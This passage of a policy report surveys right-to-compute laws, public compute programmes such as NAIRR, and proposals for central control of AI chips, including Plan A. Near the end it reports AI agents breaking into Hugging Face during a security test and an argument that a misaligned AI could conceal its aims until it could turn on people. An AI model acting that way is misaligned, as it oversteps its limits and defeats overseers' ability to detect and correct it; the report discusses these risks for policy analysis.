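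### The bills that followed

In August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, adopted a model *Right to Compute Act*. It repeats the findings, test and definitions in Montana's law almost word for word, with blanks for the name of the state and the relevant parts of its constitution. It leaves out the requirement that operators write a risk policy for critical infrastructure, but still lists getting them to write one as a compelling interest.

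New Hampshire has considered both a constitutional amendment and an ordinary bill. The amendment, CACR 6, provided that people's right to use "computation resources shall not be infringed". It was the strongest of these proposals because it would have bound future legislatures. Cornerstone's *CACR6* lists eight public submissions for the amendment and eight against, but the House committee voted 17–0 against it. The House rejected it by voice vote in January 2026.

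Two months later the same House passed HB 1124, which resembled Montana's act but added privacy to the constitutional rights cited as its basis. Ammon also sponsored this bill and had an AI tool testify aloud at the hearing. The House committee supported it 15–0. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records that a Senate committee voted 5–0 to recommend interim study and that the full Senate accepted the recommendation on 14 May. The bill did not become law. The House may have preferred a statute because legislators can amend it later, although no reason appears in the official records.

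Ohio's HB 392 states more explicitly that it restrains local governments and state agencies, and Fleeson (2025) notes in *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* that its definition of a state agency excludes the legislature. The bill protects developing and deploying computational resources as well as owning and using them. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, after five hearings, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of 2026.

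South Carolina's bill follows Montana's so closely that it repeats an apparent typing error. Both texts refer infrastructure operators to the standard "ISO/IEC 4200", but the international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The bill went to a House committee in January 2026 and had not advanced by June. Legislators in Virginia and South Dakota have considered similar measures, and one in Idaho failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. As of April 2026, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* listed Montana as the only state with such an act.

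Arizona has a narrower law than Montana's, but it may protect the owner of a home server better. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2342* (2025), which the governor approved two days after Montana's, bars cities and counties from restricting a person's lawful use of computing power in a residence, and it names AI as one such use. It also removes their power to regulate the subject, so if Phoenix passed a registration rule for home servers, an owner could challenge it without arguing about compelling interests. But the law doesn't restrain state agencies or protect a small firm with a server in its office.

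No court appears to have ruled on Montana's act yet. The nearest disputes came in August 2026, when residents of two Montana counties tried to put data-centre limits on the ballot. In Butte-Silver Bow, campaigners wanted to require voter approval to build or expand a data centre. The county said they had missed the deadline, though it had earlier given them a date a month later. *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit* (Drew, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily stopped the county from rejecting their petition, while a court in Yellowstone County upheld the rejection of a similar one. Both cases were about election deadlines. If such a measure passed, a developer could sue under the act, and a judge would have to decide whether limiting the construction of a data centre restricts the use of the computers inside.

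### Why supporters want these laws

Zolnikov argues mainly from principle, much as others defend private ownership on grounds of free thought. *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, a press release Schmauch wrote for Montana's Senate Republicans, quotes him as saying, "Computation is speech." Ammon compared the right to compute to freedom of the press and the right to bear arms.

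Supporters also worry about the number of AI bills. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute told Pluribus News that Montana's bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, and warned that rules for developers could crush start-ups and open-source models. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can pay lawyers to follow the rules of fifty states, while a programmer who gives a model away may have no income from it. Ammon similarly thought Biden's order could favour the biggest companies, and said that three giants controlling AI would be "a dystopian future".

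Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, argued from the history of the internet that the United States mostly left online business alone while Europe regulated it, and that America now has 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies while Europe has two. Regulation probably explains part of the gap, but so do America's larger supply of venture capital and its single huge market. The United States also built this lead without any right-to-compute laws, so the comparison supports restraint in general more than it supports this kind of statute.

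Supporters say government should punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that fraud and harassment would remain illegal and that states could still regulate when they had a good enough reason. Punishment after the fact works well for scams, where the police can catch the culprit and a court can order compensation, but less well for harms so large that punishing someone would do little to make up for them. The case for rules that apply in advance rests mostly on harms of that size.

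### Is there an abuse to cure?

In bilsbie's 2026 Hacker News thread *Montana passes Right to Compute act*, a commenter pointed out that laws creating a right usually come with a story about a past injustice, and asked what any Montanan had been arrested for trying to do with a computer.

Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, reply that when regulators target a new technology, people often need to write down a right they had taken for granted. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. Their closest real example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety requirements on very large AI models. The governor vetoed it, and they concede that its thresholds were meant for only the largest developers, but they fear the precedent more than the bill itself.

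Legislators can reasonably protect computers before anyone has lost one. But a law against an abuse that hasn't happened has to be written broadly, and Montana's could also block sensible rules that nobody has thought of yet. Zolnikov's earlier law, from 2023, arose from an actual dispute. It protected Bitcoin miners from what it called undue discrimination, after Missoula County had required new cryptocurrency mines to offset their electricity use with new renewable power. The dispute concerned industrial sites and their neighbours, and had little to do with computers at home.

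### Data centres and local government

The history of the mining law supports a common suspicion that right-to-compute laws mainly serve people who build data centres. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local lawmaking, told Route Fifty (*More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds*, 2026) that "corporate special interests" want to build data centres and sell AI without local limits.

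Some supporters come close to agreeing about the data centres. The Buckeye Institute's *HB392 Will Position Ohio as National Leader in AI* (2025) promises "high-value opportunities in data centers". The Frontier Institute said Montana's bill would help make the state "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment". Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) objects to the bill's exception for data-centre nuisances, because hostile towns might use it to raise energy rates and extract money from data centres once they are built. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* includes the Chamber of Commerce and several free-market groups, but no organisation of people who run AI at home. The only listed opponent, from the environmental group Alliance for the Great Lakes, testified about data centres' water use.

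Supporters can answer that a right still has value when large companies also benefit from it. Freedom of the press, for example, benefits both newspaper chains and someone with a photocopier. Supporters can also point to the nuisance exception in ALEC's model legislation. The Mackinac Center says legislators can deal with data-centre zoning separately.

The act's exception for nuisances is narrow. In common law, a nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with a public right, such as constant noise at night. A higher electricity bill probably doesn't count as one. A county that limited data centres to keep electricity cheap would therefore have to persuade a judge that cheap electricity is an interest of the highest order, or that its limit doesn't restrict computing. Courts haven't said how they would treat ordinary zoning under the act.

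More of these conflicts are likely, because legislators have become much less welcoming to data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), Bernard, who tracks the subject for an environmental justice group, found that about 11% of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures created or increased incentives for data centres, down from about 32% of 308 earlier bills. Developers can also challenge local limits on property grounds. A federal lawsuit against a moratorium on data centres in Hill County, Texas, seeks $100 million on those grounds, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

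Arizona's law shows that a state can protect computers in homes without giving data centres the same protection. Legislators who mainly want to help families could extend it to state agencies and small offices. Montana's broader act would better suit legislators who also want data centres, and they would do better to say so openly.

### What the laws leave to companies

Right-to-compute laws protect only a negative right, so they don't provide anyone with computing power. Bryce Chinault, also of the Abundance Institute, supported New Hampshire's bill by telling legislators that industries such as biomedical research rely on "affordable, scalable computing". The bill might have prevented rules that make computing more expensive, but it included no money for laboratories that already couldn't afford the chips.

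These laws also don't stop a manufacturer from locking a device so that it runs only approved software. Montana's act doesn't apply to companies, and it expressly preserves their rights under copyright and patent law. Someone who breaks a digital lock to run an open-weight model could still face a claim under federal copyright law. Supporters would say that the buyer accepted the lock and can choose another product next time, which is fair as long as an alternative exists. But only a few companies make advanced chips, and they might all adopt similar locks.

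The act could even make some remedies harder. Suppose Montana adopted a rule like the one Goodman proposes, requiring cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms. The rule could help a clinic that a cloud company had turned away, but the company owns the computers, so it could argue that the rule restricts the lawful use of its own computational resources and demand that the state prove the restriction necessary.

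## The case for publicly provided compute

Supporters of public provision think the freedom to buy chips is worth little to people who can't afford them, and they want governments to fund access for those people. Some worry about university researchers, some about countries whose firms rent all their compute from American cloud providers, and some about poor households that will have to use worse AI than their neighbours. So far, nearly all the public money has gone to researchers.

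### Why the state should pay

The economic argument is that markets undersupply public goods. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) uses the economist's definition of a public good, which is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that doesn't run out as more people use it. Scientific knowledge fits this definition well. A university that works out how a disease spreads can't charge everyone who benefits, so it depends on grants, and few grants are large enough to buy hundreds of data-centre chips. As more research comes to need AI, the institutions that give away the most knowledge will be among the least able to pay for the computing power they need.

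Advocates of publicly provided compute cite AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MatterGen, which proposes new materials. Both examples support the claim that compute can produce valuable science. But Google DeepMind made AlphaFold2 and Microsoft made MatterGen, and both companies released their work, so markets sometimes supply this kind of public good.

A better argument for independent compute is that companies have reasons to avoid some research. In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, says AI companies may know of dangers in their products and keep quiet about them. The article compares this with tobacco companies and lung cancer. EleutherAI wanted to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for bioweapons. Such experiments require access to a model's internals.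 Outsiders don't have that access to commercial frontier models, even with a ChatGPT subscription, so the laboratory trained its own models.

Other supporters are more concerned with market power. In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University study, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) favour competition from the state in a market that a few firms dominate. One form is a public option, a government-run service that exists alongside private ones, as public libraries do alongside bookshops. Sitaraman and Parek add that governments are increasingly wary of depending on large foreign companies.

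That last aim can conflict with wider access, as Davies and Vipra point out. A government that wants to keep up with the United States and China will be tempted to give its chips to a few promising companies. If it mainly wanted AI to serve neglected needs, it might give the chips to hospitals and charities, which are unlikely to produce a national champion.

### Fairness and the idea of a right to AI

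In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), the journalist James O'Malley describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and repeatedly using up the allowance, after which the service stops answering for hours or even days. The next tier costs $100 a month for five times the allowance. O'Malley could afford it by giving up Netflix and a few other subscriptions, and admits that this is only annoying, but people with less money can't make the same trade. If AI agents one day manage people's savings and argue with the benefits office for them, how effectively people can act will depend partly on how much compute they can buy.

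The case for publicly provided compute depends on AI being very useful and staying expensive. If prices keep falling, poor families will soon be able to afford the AI that rich families have today, which may be enough for writing a letter or understanding a medical diagnosis. It would help much less in a dispute with an insurer that has a newer model, because relative strength matters there. The case for helping poor households is therefore strongest for the same adversarial uses that worry people who want AI for self-defence.

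*Access to Generative AI* (Chen, Reslan and Malfacini, 2026) describes how a technology can go from a privilege to a right. It starts as a luxury, becomes cheap and common, and turns into a right once people without it can no longer participate properly in society. Broadband has followed this path in some countries. In 2010, Finland made a connection of one megabit per second a legal entitlement.

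AI hasn't clearly reached that point. People can still apply for a job or see a doctor without it, though this could change quickly if employers and public offices start to assume that everybody has an AI assistant. A right to AI would also be harder to define than a right to broadband. Finland could set a minimum speed, but a legislature would have to decide how good a model people are entitled to and how much they may use it, then raise both as models improve.

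Free models don't remove the need for compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, examines what an AI system would need to qualify as a "digital public good", a label that an international alliance gives to open software and data that help with development. No AI system had formally received the label. A model's licence may let anyone use it, but the computers, data and expertise needed to run it are mostly somewhere else. The report recommends a strategy for public-interest compute that covers running models as well as building them, which would help users like O'Malley and the four-doctor clinic, who only want to use a finished model.

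### Clusters, vouchers, subsidies and allowances

A state-owned cluster is the oldest method. The government buys a large computer, usually houses it at a university or national laboratory, and invites applications. Experts judge the proposals, and successful applicants receive free hours on the machine for a stated project, but no ownership of the machine. They can generally choose their own open-weight model or train a new one, and the chips sit close together on a fast network, which large training runs need. The method is slow because the government has to find a site, power and staff before anyone can use the cluster.

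Some governments leave more of the decisions to the universities. In New York, the state provides much of the money for a shared centre, and scientists at the member universities make the technical choices. In a California scheme called CENIC AIR, community colleges and state universities own a share of the hardware and specialists operate it for them, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which helps to run the scheme. More than 20 campuses take part. A college with no machine room can therefore own part of the equipment, which would make it much harder to cut off than a college that had only won a grant of computer time.

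A voucher is state-funded credit that the user can spend at an approved commercial cloud. Officials decide who qualifies, but the user chooses the supplier and can often start within days. A voucher would suit the clinic because it could spend the credit on a note-taking service as easily as on rented chips. But the credit buys less whenever the supplier raises prices, and once it runs out, the clinic has to pay the full rate again.

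Subsidised rental moves some of that risk to the government, which agrees a price with cloud companies and pays part of the hourly charge. The user pays the rest, which discourages people from reserving chips they don't need but excludes anyone who can't afford their share.

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested the most individual version, wondering whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a hypothetical model at the time, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Its advantage over cash is that it should gain value as AI takes over more of the economy, so people whose jobs disappeared would still own part of the technology that replaced them.

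It was a passing thought rather than a plan, and it left out who would pay and who would set the size of the slice. A slice of GPT-7 would also be a claim on one company's service, with the usual risks of a subscription, and OpenAI would be selling the compute to whoever paid for the scheme. Because slices could be resold, people short of money would probably sell theirs to companies that wanted more compute, and would then have an income but no AI.

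An equal share of the world's AI compute would be small for now. Judging by Google's share, the world had around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is one H100 for every 400 people, or less than four minutes a day each. Each person would get more use than this suggests, because one chip can answer many people at once, but no compute would be left for training new models.

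A government could start much smaller by paying for subscriptions. The United States similarly discounted internet service by up to $30 a month for low-income households, about 23 million of which received the discount in early 2024. A $20 monthly AI subscription for the same number of households would cost about $5.5 billion a year. But such an allowance can be insecure. The money for the internet discount ran out in mid-2024, Congress didn't renew it, and the households went back to paying full price.

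### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, is the main federal programme. The National Science Foundation, or NSF, started it as a pilot in January 2024, and it now involves 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits. It mostly shares out computers that other organisations own. Researchers, teachers and students apply through one website, and NSF matches them with a federal supercomputer or resources donated by a partner.

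Donations to NAIRR vary widely. Nvidia pledged $30 million, of which $24 million was time on its own cloud, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. One partner offered a million GPU-hours, equal to about 114 GPUs running for a year. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to Claude, and a company that provides online coding notebooks offered them for 20,000 students. Because outside partners donate these resources, Sitaraman and Parek classify NAIRR as outsourced provision. It was quick to set up, but the government has learned less about running AI infrastructure than it would have by building some.

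Uptake has grown steadily from a low base. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. One team trained a model to identify crop pests from pictures, and another is developing software to plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. By September 2026 the total was about 900 research teams and educators (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*), a small number for a country with several thousand colleges.

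Nagar and Eaves estimated NAIRR's capacity in 2025 at 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which is roughly 5,000 H100s. The estimate is rough, and another way of counting could easily double it, since the chipmaker Cerebras alone had offered access to up to four exaflops. But even 10,000 H100s would be a small fraction of the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI. If NAIRR has the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, that data centre could do a year of NAIRR's work in about six days. NAIRR would need almost eight years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, even if it stopped everything else and ran at its theoretical peak.

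In January 2023, a task force requested by Congress recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). For fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ lists $30 million for the NAIRR pilot. That would buy 750 Nvidia H100 GPUs at $40,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that NSF is making it permanent. In September, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with a single national website, training and user support. The centre won't buy any computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A companion award of $24.5 million pays for a platform that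 helps scientists share data. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, says its designers had smaller institutions particularly in mind. These services are useful, since a biologist with free GPU-hours may not know how to use them, but they don't reduce the shortage of chips.

In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional hubs, which may provide more hardware. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, says it will support ten hubs at first. Each might therefore get about $10 million, plus whatever states, companies and philanthropists add.

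New York's Empire AI began in 2024 with plans for about $400 million in public and private money. Its computers are at the University at Buffalo, where hydroelectric power is plentiful. The site also brings some of the benefits of AI to a region far from New York City. Only researchers at member institutions can use the computers.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cluster meant for start-ups and researchers. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would still have to fund the chips after that.

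### Britain, Europe, India and China

Britain has concentrated its money on a few large machines. The biggest in its AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so its capacity is roughly what Nagar and Eaves estimate for the whole of NAIRR. Researchers apply for time and pay nothing, and some calls for applications are open to small companies. The government has promised to increase the Resource's total capacity twentyfold by 2030.

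The European Union shares supercomputers among its members through EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. According to Nagar and Eaves, academics and public bodies can use the machines free, and so can companies that publish their results. The newer AI Factories are more openly commercial, and each combines a supercomputer with training and advice for local start-ups and industry. The EU originally planned at least 15 by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. By October 2025 it had selected 19 sites. It also wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory would be the first public project in this group to approach the size of a leading company's data centre, although private investors would have to provide much of the money.

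India subsidises the rental of privately owned GPUs through a government marketplace, where the state pays up to 40% of the bill. The IndiaAI Mission, which runs the scheme, has a budget of about ₹103.7 billion (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, slightly less than half of it for compute. Start-ups, researchers, students, small businesses and public bodies can apply. By late 2025 the marketplace listed more than 38,000 chips at an average of about ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. The 38,000 figure counts chips of several kinds and ages that suppliers have agreed to offer, so it is a poor guide to how many are in use. But India has made far more chips available to small users than NAIRR has, and it has budgeted several times as much a year for them.

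China's effort goes well beyond research. Nagar and Eaves describe more than 30 city computing centres and a national network meant to make compute work like a public utility, with universities and companies paying for what they use. Many of the data centres are in western provinces with cheap clean energy, while most demand comes from the east. American export controls limit how many advanced chips the network can have.

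None of these programmes takes applications from households that just want to use AI. A student in India can get cheap GPU time, and an American student may use NAIRR in class, but in both cases the purpose is learning or research. The clinic might qualify in India as a small business. In Britain or the United States, it would probably have to turn its note-taking into a research project. O'Malley's argument has had almost no effect on what governments fund.

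### How much researchers need

Universities have fallen behind companies. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. They also found that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Russell Wald of Stanford University's AI institute told Marketplace in 2025 that even the best-resourced universities typically had a few hundred advanced GPUs.

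These numbers measure a gap, which doesn't necessarily mean that researchers need more compute. Aeronautical engineers do good work at universities, even though universities don't build airliners. The need depends on whether researchers are giving up valuable projects because they can't get the chips.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions and found that most could use between one and eight GPUs at a time, often for only a few days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their compute at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and people frustrated about compute may have been more likely to respond. The study also showed that better software can greatly reduce the computing time needed to train a model. It reproduced the training of a one-billion-parameter model in 18 days on four GPUs. The original developers had used 64 GPUs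 for three days, so the new method needed a little over a third as many GPU-days, although a model of that size is tiny by current standards.

In a larger survey, *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questioned more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. More of these researchers, however, named talent than compute as the main reason for a project's success, as the limit on their choice of projects and as their priority for extra money. Most academics did not name compute as their main constraint. The study warned that a programme such as NAIRR might do little to close the gap with industry if it provided compute but neglected people.

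This is good evidence against the idea that universities lack only chips, but it has limits. It appeared in April 2023, before the rush to build large language models had changed what much of the field works on. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. A professor who has never had more than eight GPUs will have chosen questions that eight GPUs can answer, and may truthfully report that compute isn't the problem. The researchers who would feel the shortage most may already have left for companies.

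A minority of projects probably account for most of the need for public compute. Studying how training shapes a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, while much other AI research takes very few. This favours giving some teams large allocations over giving everyone a small one, which is difficult for programmes that need support from politicians in fifty states.

### Objections to public compute

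The most obvious objection is cost. Matching the 300,000 H100-equivalents in that one rented data centre would take about $12 billion in chips, more than NSF's entire annual budget. Companies would have moved on before the government finished building, and the government would struggle to match leading laboratories' salaries. These problems are close to decisive against a publicly funded laboratory that tries to compete at the frontier, but they are a much weaker argument against giving scientists more computer time. Expanding NAIRR to ten times its present capacity would take about $2 billion in chips, less than the task force recommended for the programme, and universities have run large supercomputers successfully for decades.

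Hardware also loses value quickly. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, as Scott Alexander estimates, chips that cost $100 million now could be replaced for about $34 million in three years. NAIRR has already lost a machine this way. The Department of Energy contributed time on Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, to the pilot, but switched it off in November 2024, ten months after NAIRR began. Renting avoids this risk but exposes the government to price rises like the one in early 2026. Owning enough hardware for steady demand and renting more for the peaks seems sensible if the government budgets for replacements from the start.

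One complaint is that public compute sends taxpayers' money to the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers risk "simply subsidising incumbent companies", and Sitaraman and Parek make the same complaint about outsourcing in general. It also applies to state-owned clusters, since Isambard-AI is full of Nvidia chips. Donations cost the public less but also help incumbents, because they train a generation of researchers on the donors' products. They are also hard to reconcile with Biderman's case for research that needs no help from the companies it examines.

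Governments can support competition with Nvidia by buying its rivals' chips. Finland's LUMI, one of EuroHPC's largest machines, uses AMD chips, and a British supercomputer in Cambridge uses Intel's. These purchases bring the rivals revenue and give programmers a reason to write software for their chips. George Hotz identified software as the main obstacle to competition. In the short run, scientists have to adapt code they wrote for Nvidia. Davies and Vipra want governments to plan such purchases as part of industrial policy, attach conditions to the use of public compute and keep industry lobbyists away from the strategy. They also recommend separate measures against market concentration, since even a well-run public cluster does not reduce the cloud companies' power.

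Political control may be the hardest objection to answer. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and the House bill offered $7 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social scientists. That same summer, the government promised $5 billion for AI in the research it supports (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). A scientist might therefore gain compute but lose the grant that paid for the laboratory. Politicians can also favor some subjects over others. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they didn't fit the new administration's priorities. It could presumably withdraw GPU-hours from projects for the same reason.

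Supporters can reply by proposing to move decisions away from ministers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In the ones that lasted, most users could usually take part in changing the rules. The paper includes NAIRR and EuroHPC among the AI resources held in common, which is a generous description. NAIRR's users are getting a forum for feedback, but NSF still oversees the programme. The description better fits the California colleges that own shares in their hardware.

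Even a well-protected public cluster requires users to explain their plans and wait for permission. University teams are used to this because they already do it for grants. But someone who wants a private computer to avoid asking permission would find public compute a poor substitute, however generous the allocation.

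## The case for controlling compute centrally

Supporters of central control want certain buyers, mostly companies with thousands of chips, to ask permission even when they pay for the chips themselves. They argue that a serious mistake with very powerful AI could harm people who never chose to use it, and that governments can control chips much more easily than anything else that goes into a model.

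### Why chips are easier to govern than models

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the easiest of these to govern, partly because large amounts of it are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a lot of cooling equipment and as much electricity as a town. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres that drew more than 100 megawatts, and most large data centres are easy to find in satellite images. However, the images don't show what the chips are calculating, and a determined government could build data centres underground.

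Access to chips can also be restricted. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and only one customer can use it at a time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has downloaded a research paper can share it for free. The American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and failed again with PGP about twenty years later.

Officials can count chips and look up how fast each type is, so a rule can have a clear threshold. They have no comparable way to measure a country's AI talent, and civil liberties rightly limit what they may do to control it.

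Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and those took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

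Sastry and colleagues expect that leaving chips alone and punishing harmful uses of AI, as supporters of right-to-compute laws propose, would be too late in the worst cases. A finished model runs on so little hardware that nobody could find every copy, and thieves might steal a model its developer meant to keep secret. A dangerous model could also do damage inside the company that made it, before any customer had used it. During training, by contrast, the project is still large, expensive and controlled by one organisation.

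### Monitoring, allocation and restriction

A government can use compute to learn what AI developers are doing, to decide which of them get to do more, or to stop a developer. People who support one of these uses often oppose another.

Monitoring could begin with a registry in which chipmakers and resellers report every sale of an AI chip. Auditors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and engineers haven't yet found a cheap way to add one. Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs. It may be possible to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, since chips that serve the public need constant internet traffic, while training chips usually read data stored on site.

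Better information can reduce tension between rivals. In the late 1950s, American politicians' false belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union created pressure to build more missiles. Two countries that can see each other's data centres are less likely to make that mistake about AI. But a regulator that knew what every leading laboratory was doing would be an attractive target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and a regulator's employee who left to join a laboratory could take its competitors' secrets along.

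Allocation means changing who has compute. The National AI Research Resource does this on a small scale by giving university teams free computer time. A government could also favour defensive uses of AI, such as finding flaws in software before criminals do, or slow the whole field by limiting the supply of chips.

Restriction is the form of control that private owners fear. The simplest method is to refuse an export licence. Engineers could also limit how fast chips communicate with one another, so that each chip would work well alone but a thousand would make a poor training cluster. Chips might also be designed to require approval from several parties before starting a very large job. Most of these hardware methods need more research, and the nineteen authors disagree about which would be desirable. They would use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before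 anyone has done harm.

### What the law already requires

American export controls are the main restriction in force. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The first version of the rule depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for Chinese customers that exchanged it more slowly. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover those too. One of Scott Alexander's readers predicted that restrictions on home computers would follow the same pattern of workarounds and stricter rules. Controls can also be loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped the caps within months.

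The January 2026 rule also made exports easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. President Trump had announced a month earlier that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra.

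To benefit from the new policy, an exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American order. For each product, the total computing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers, so that a military laboratory can't rent the chips over the internet. The exporter must name intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's agreement before passing on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the application. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter stated.

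Alexander compared these identity checks and performance tests with Plan A. The comparison fairly illustrates how much paperwork the chip industry already tolerates. But the requirements apply only to companies that want to sell to China under the more generous policy, not to sales to American buyers.

A second group of laws applies when a model's training passes a certain amount of compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which also created the CalCompute consortium, starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers above that level must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety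 framework. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in 2027, that requires incident reports within 72 hours. All three laws depend heavily on self-reporting by developers, which the United Nations brief says cannot replace outside oversight.

None of these laws stops an American or European from buying a graphics card and running a model on it at home. An original tinybox running at full speed would need about 430 years to reach the European threshold and ten times as long to reach California's. People may notice indirect effects, as in 2024, when Meta withheld some open-weight models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation there.

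Export controls meant for data centres have also affected private buyers in China. The 2023 rules covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, because it was fast enough for serious AI work. Nvidia then sold Chinese gamers a slower version.

### What Plan A is meant to prevent

Existing laws would allow a company to build superintelligence as long as it filed the right reports, but two recent proposals would not. The better known is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, through a story about the next fourteen years. In the story, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

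Kokotajlo expects AI to be doing all AI research by about the end of 2028. Each generation of AI could then design a better one much faster than people can, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. The companies or officials in charge might lose control of the resulting AI, or keep control and gain far more power than anyone has had before.

In an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Rodriguez described how OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test, and asked why developers couldn't just learn from each such failure. Kokotajlo replied that a capable AI with the wrong aims might recognise the problem and hide it until it no longer needed to, so developers would see the small failures but miss the fatal one. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not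 turn on people.

That last judgement is very hard to check, and Plan A depends on something like it. Anyone who expects AI to improve slowly or remain easy to correct would have good reason to reject the plan's controls. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, answers that nobody expects governments to adopt it until the danger is much more obvious, which happens around 2028 or 2029 in the story.

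### How Plan A would work

The plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) starts with an agreement between the United States and China, because each government fears that slowing down alone would give the other the lead. The two governments would try to make cheating visible, so that neither had to trust the other's promises.

Supporters of central control would begin with new chips. Every factory that makes AI chips would have to register with its government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed buyers. Buyers such as Google would also have to register, submit to inspections and ask permission before reselling anything. This is the easiest part, since only a few factories can make the chips.

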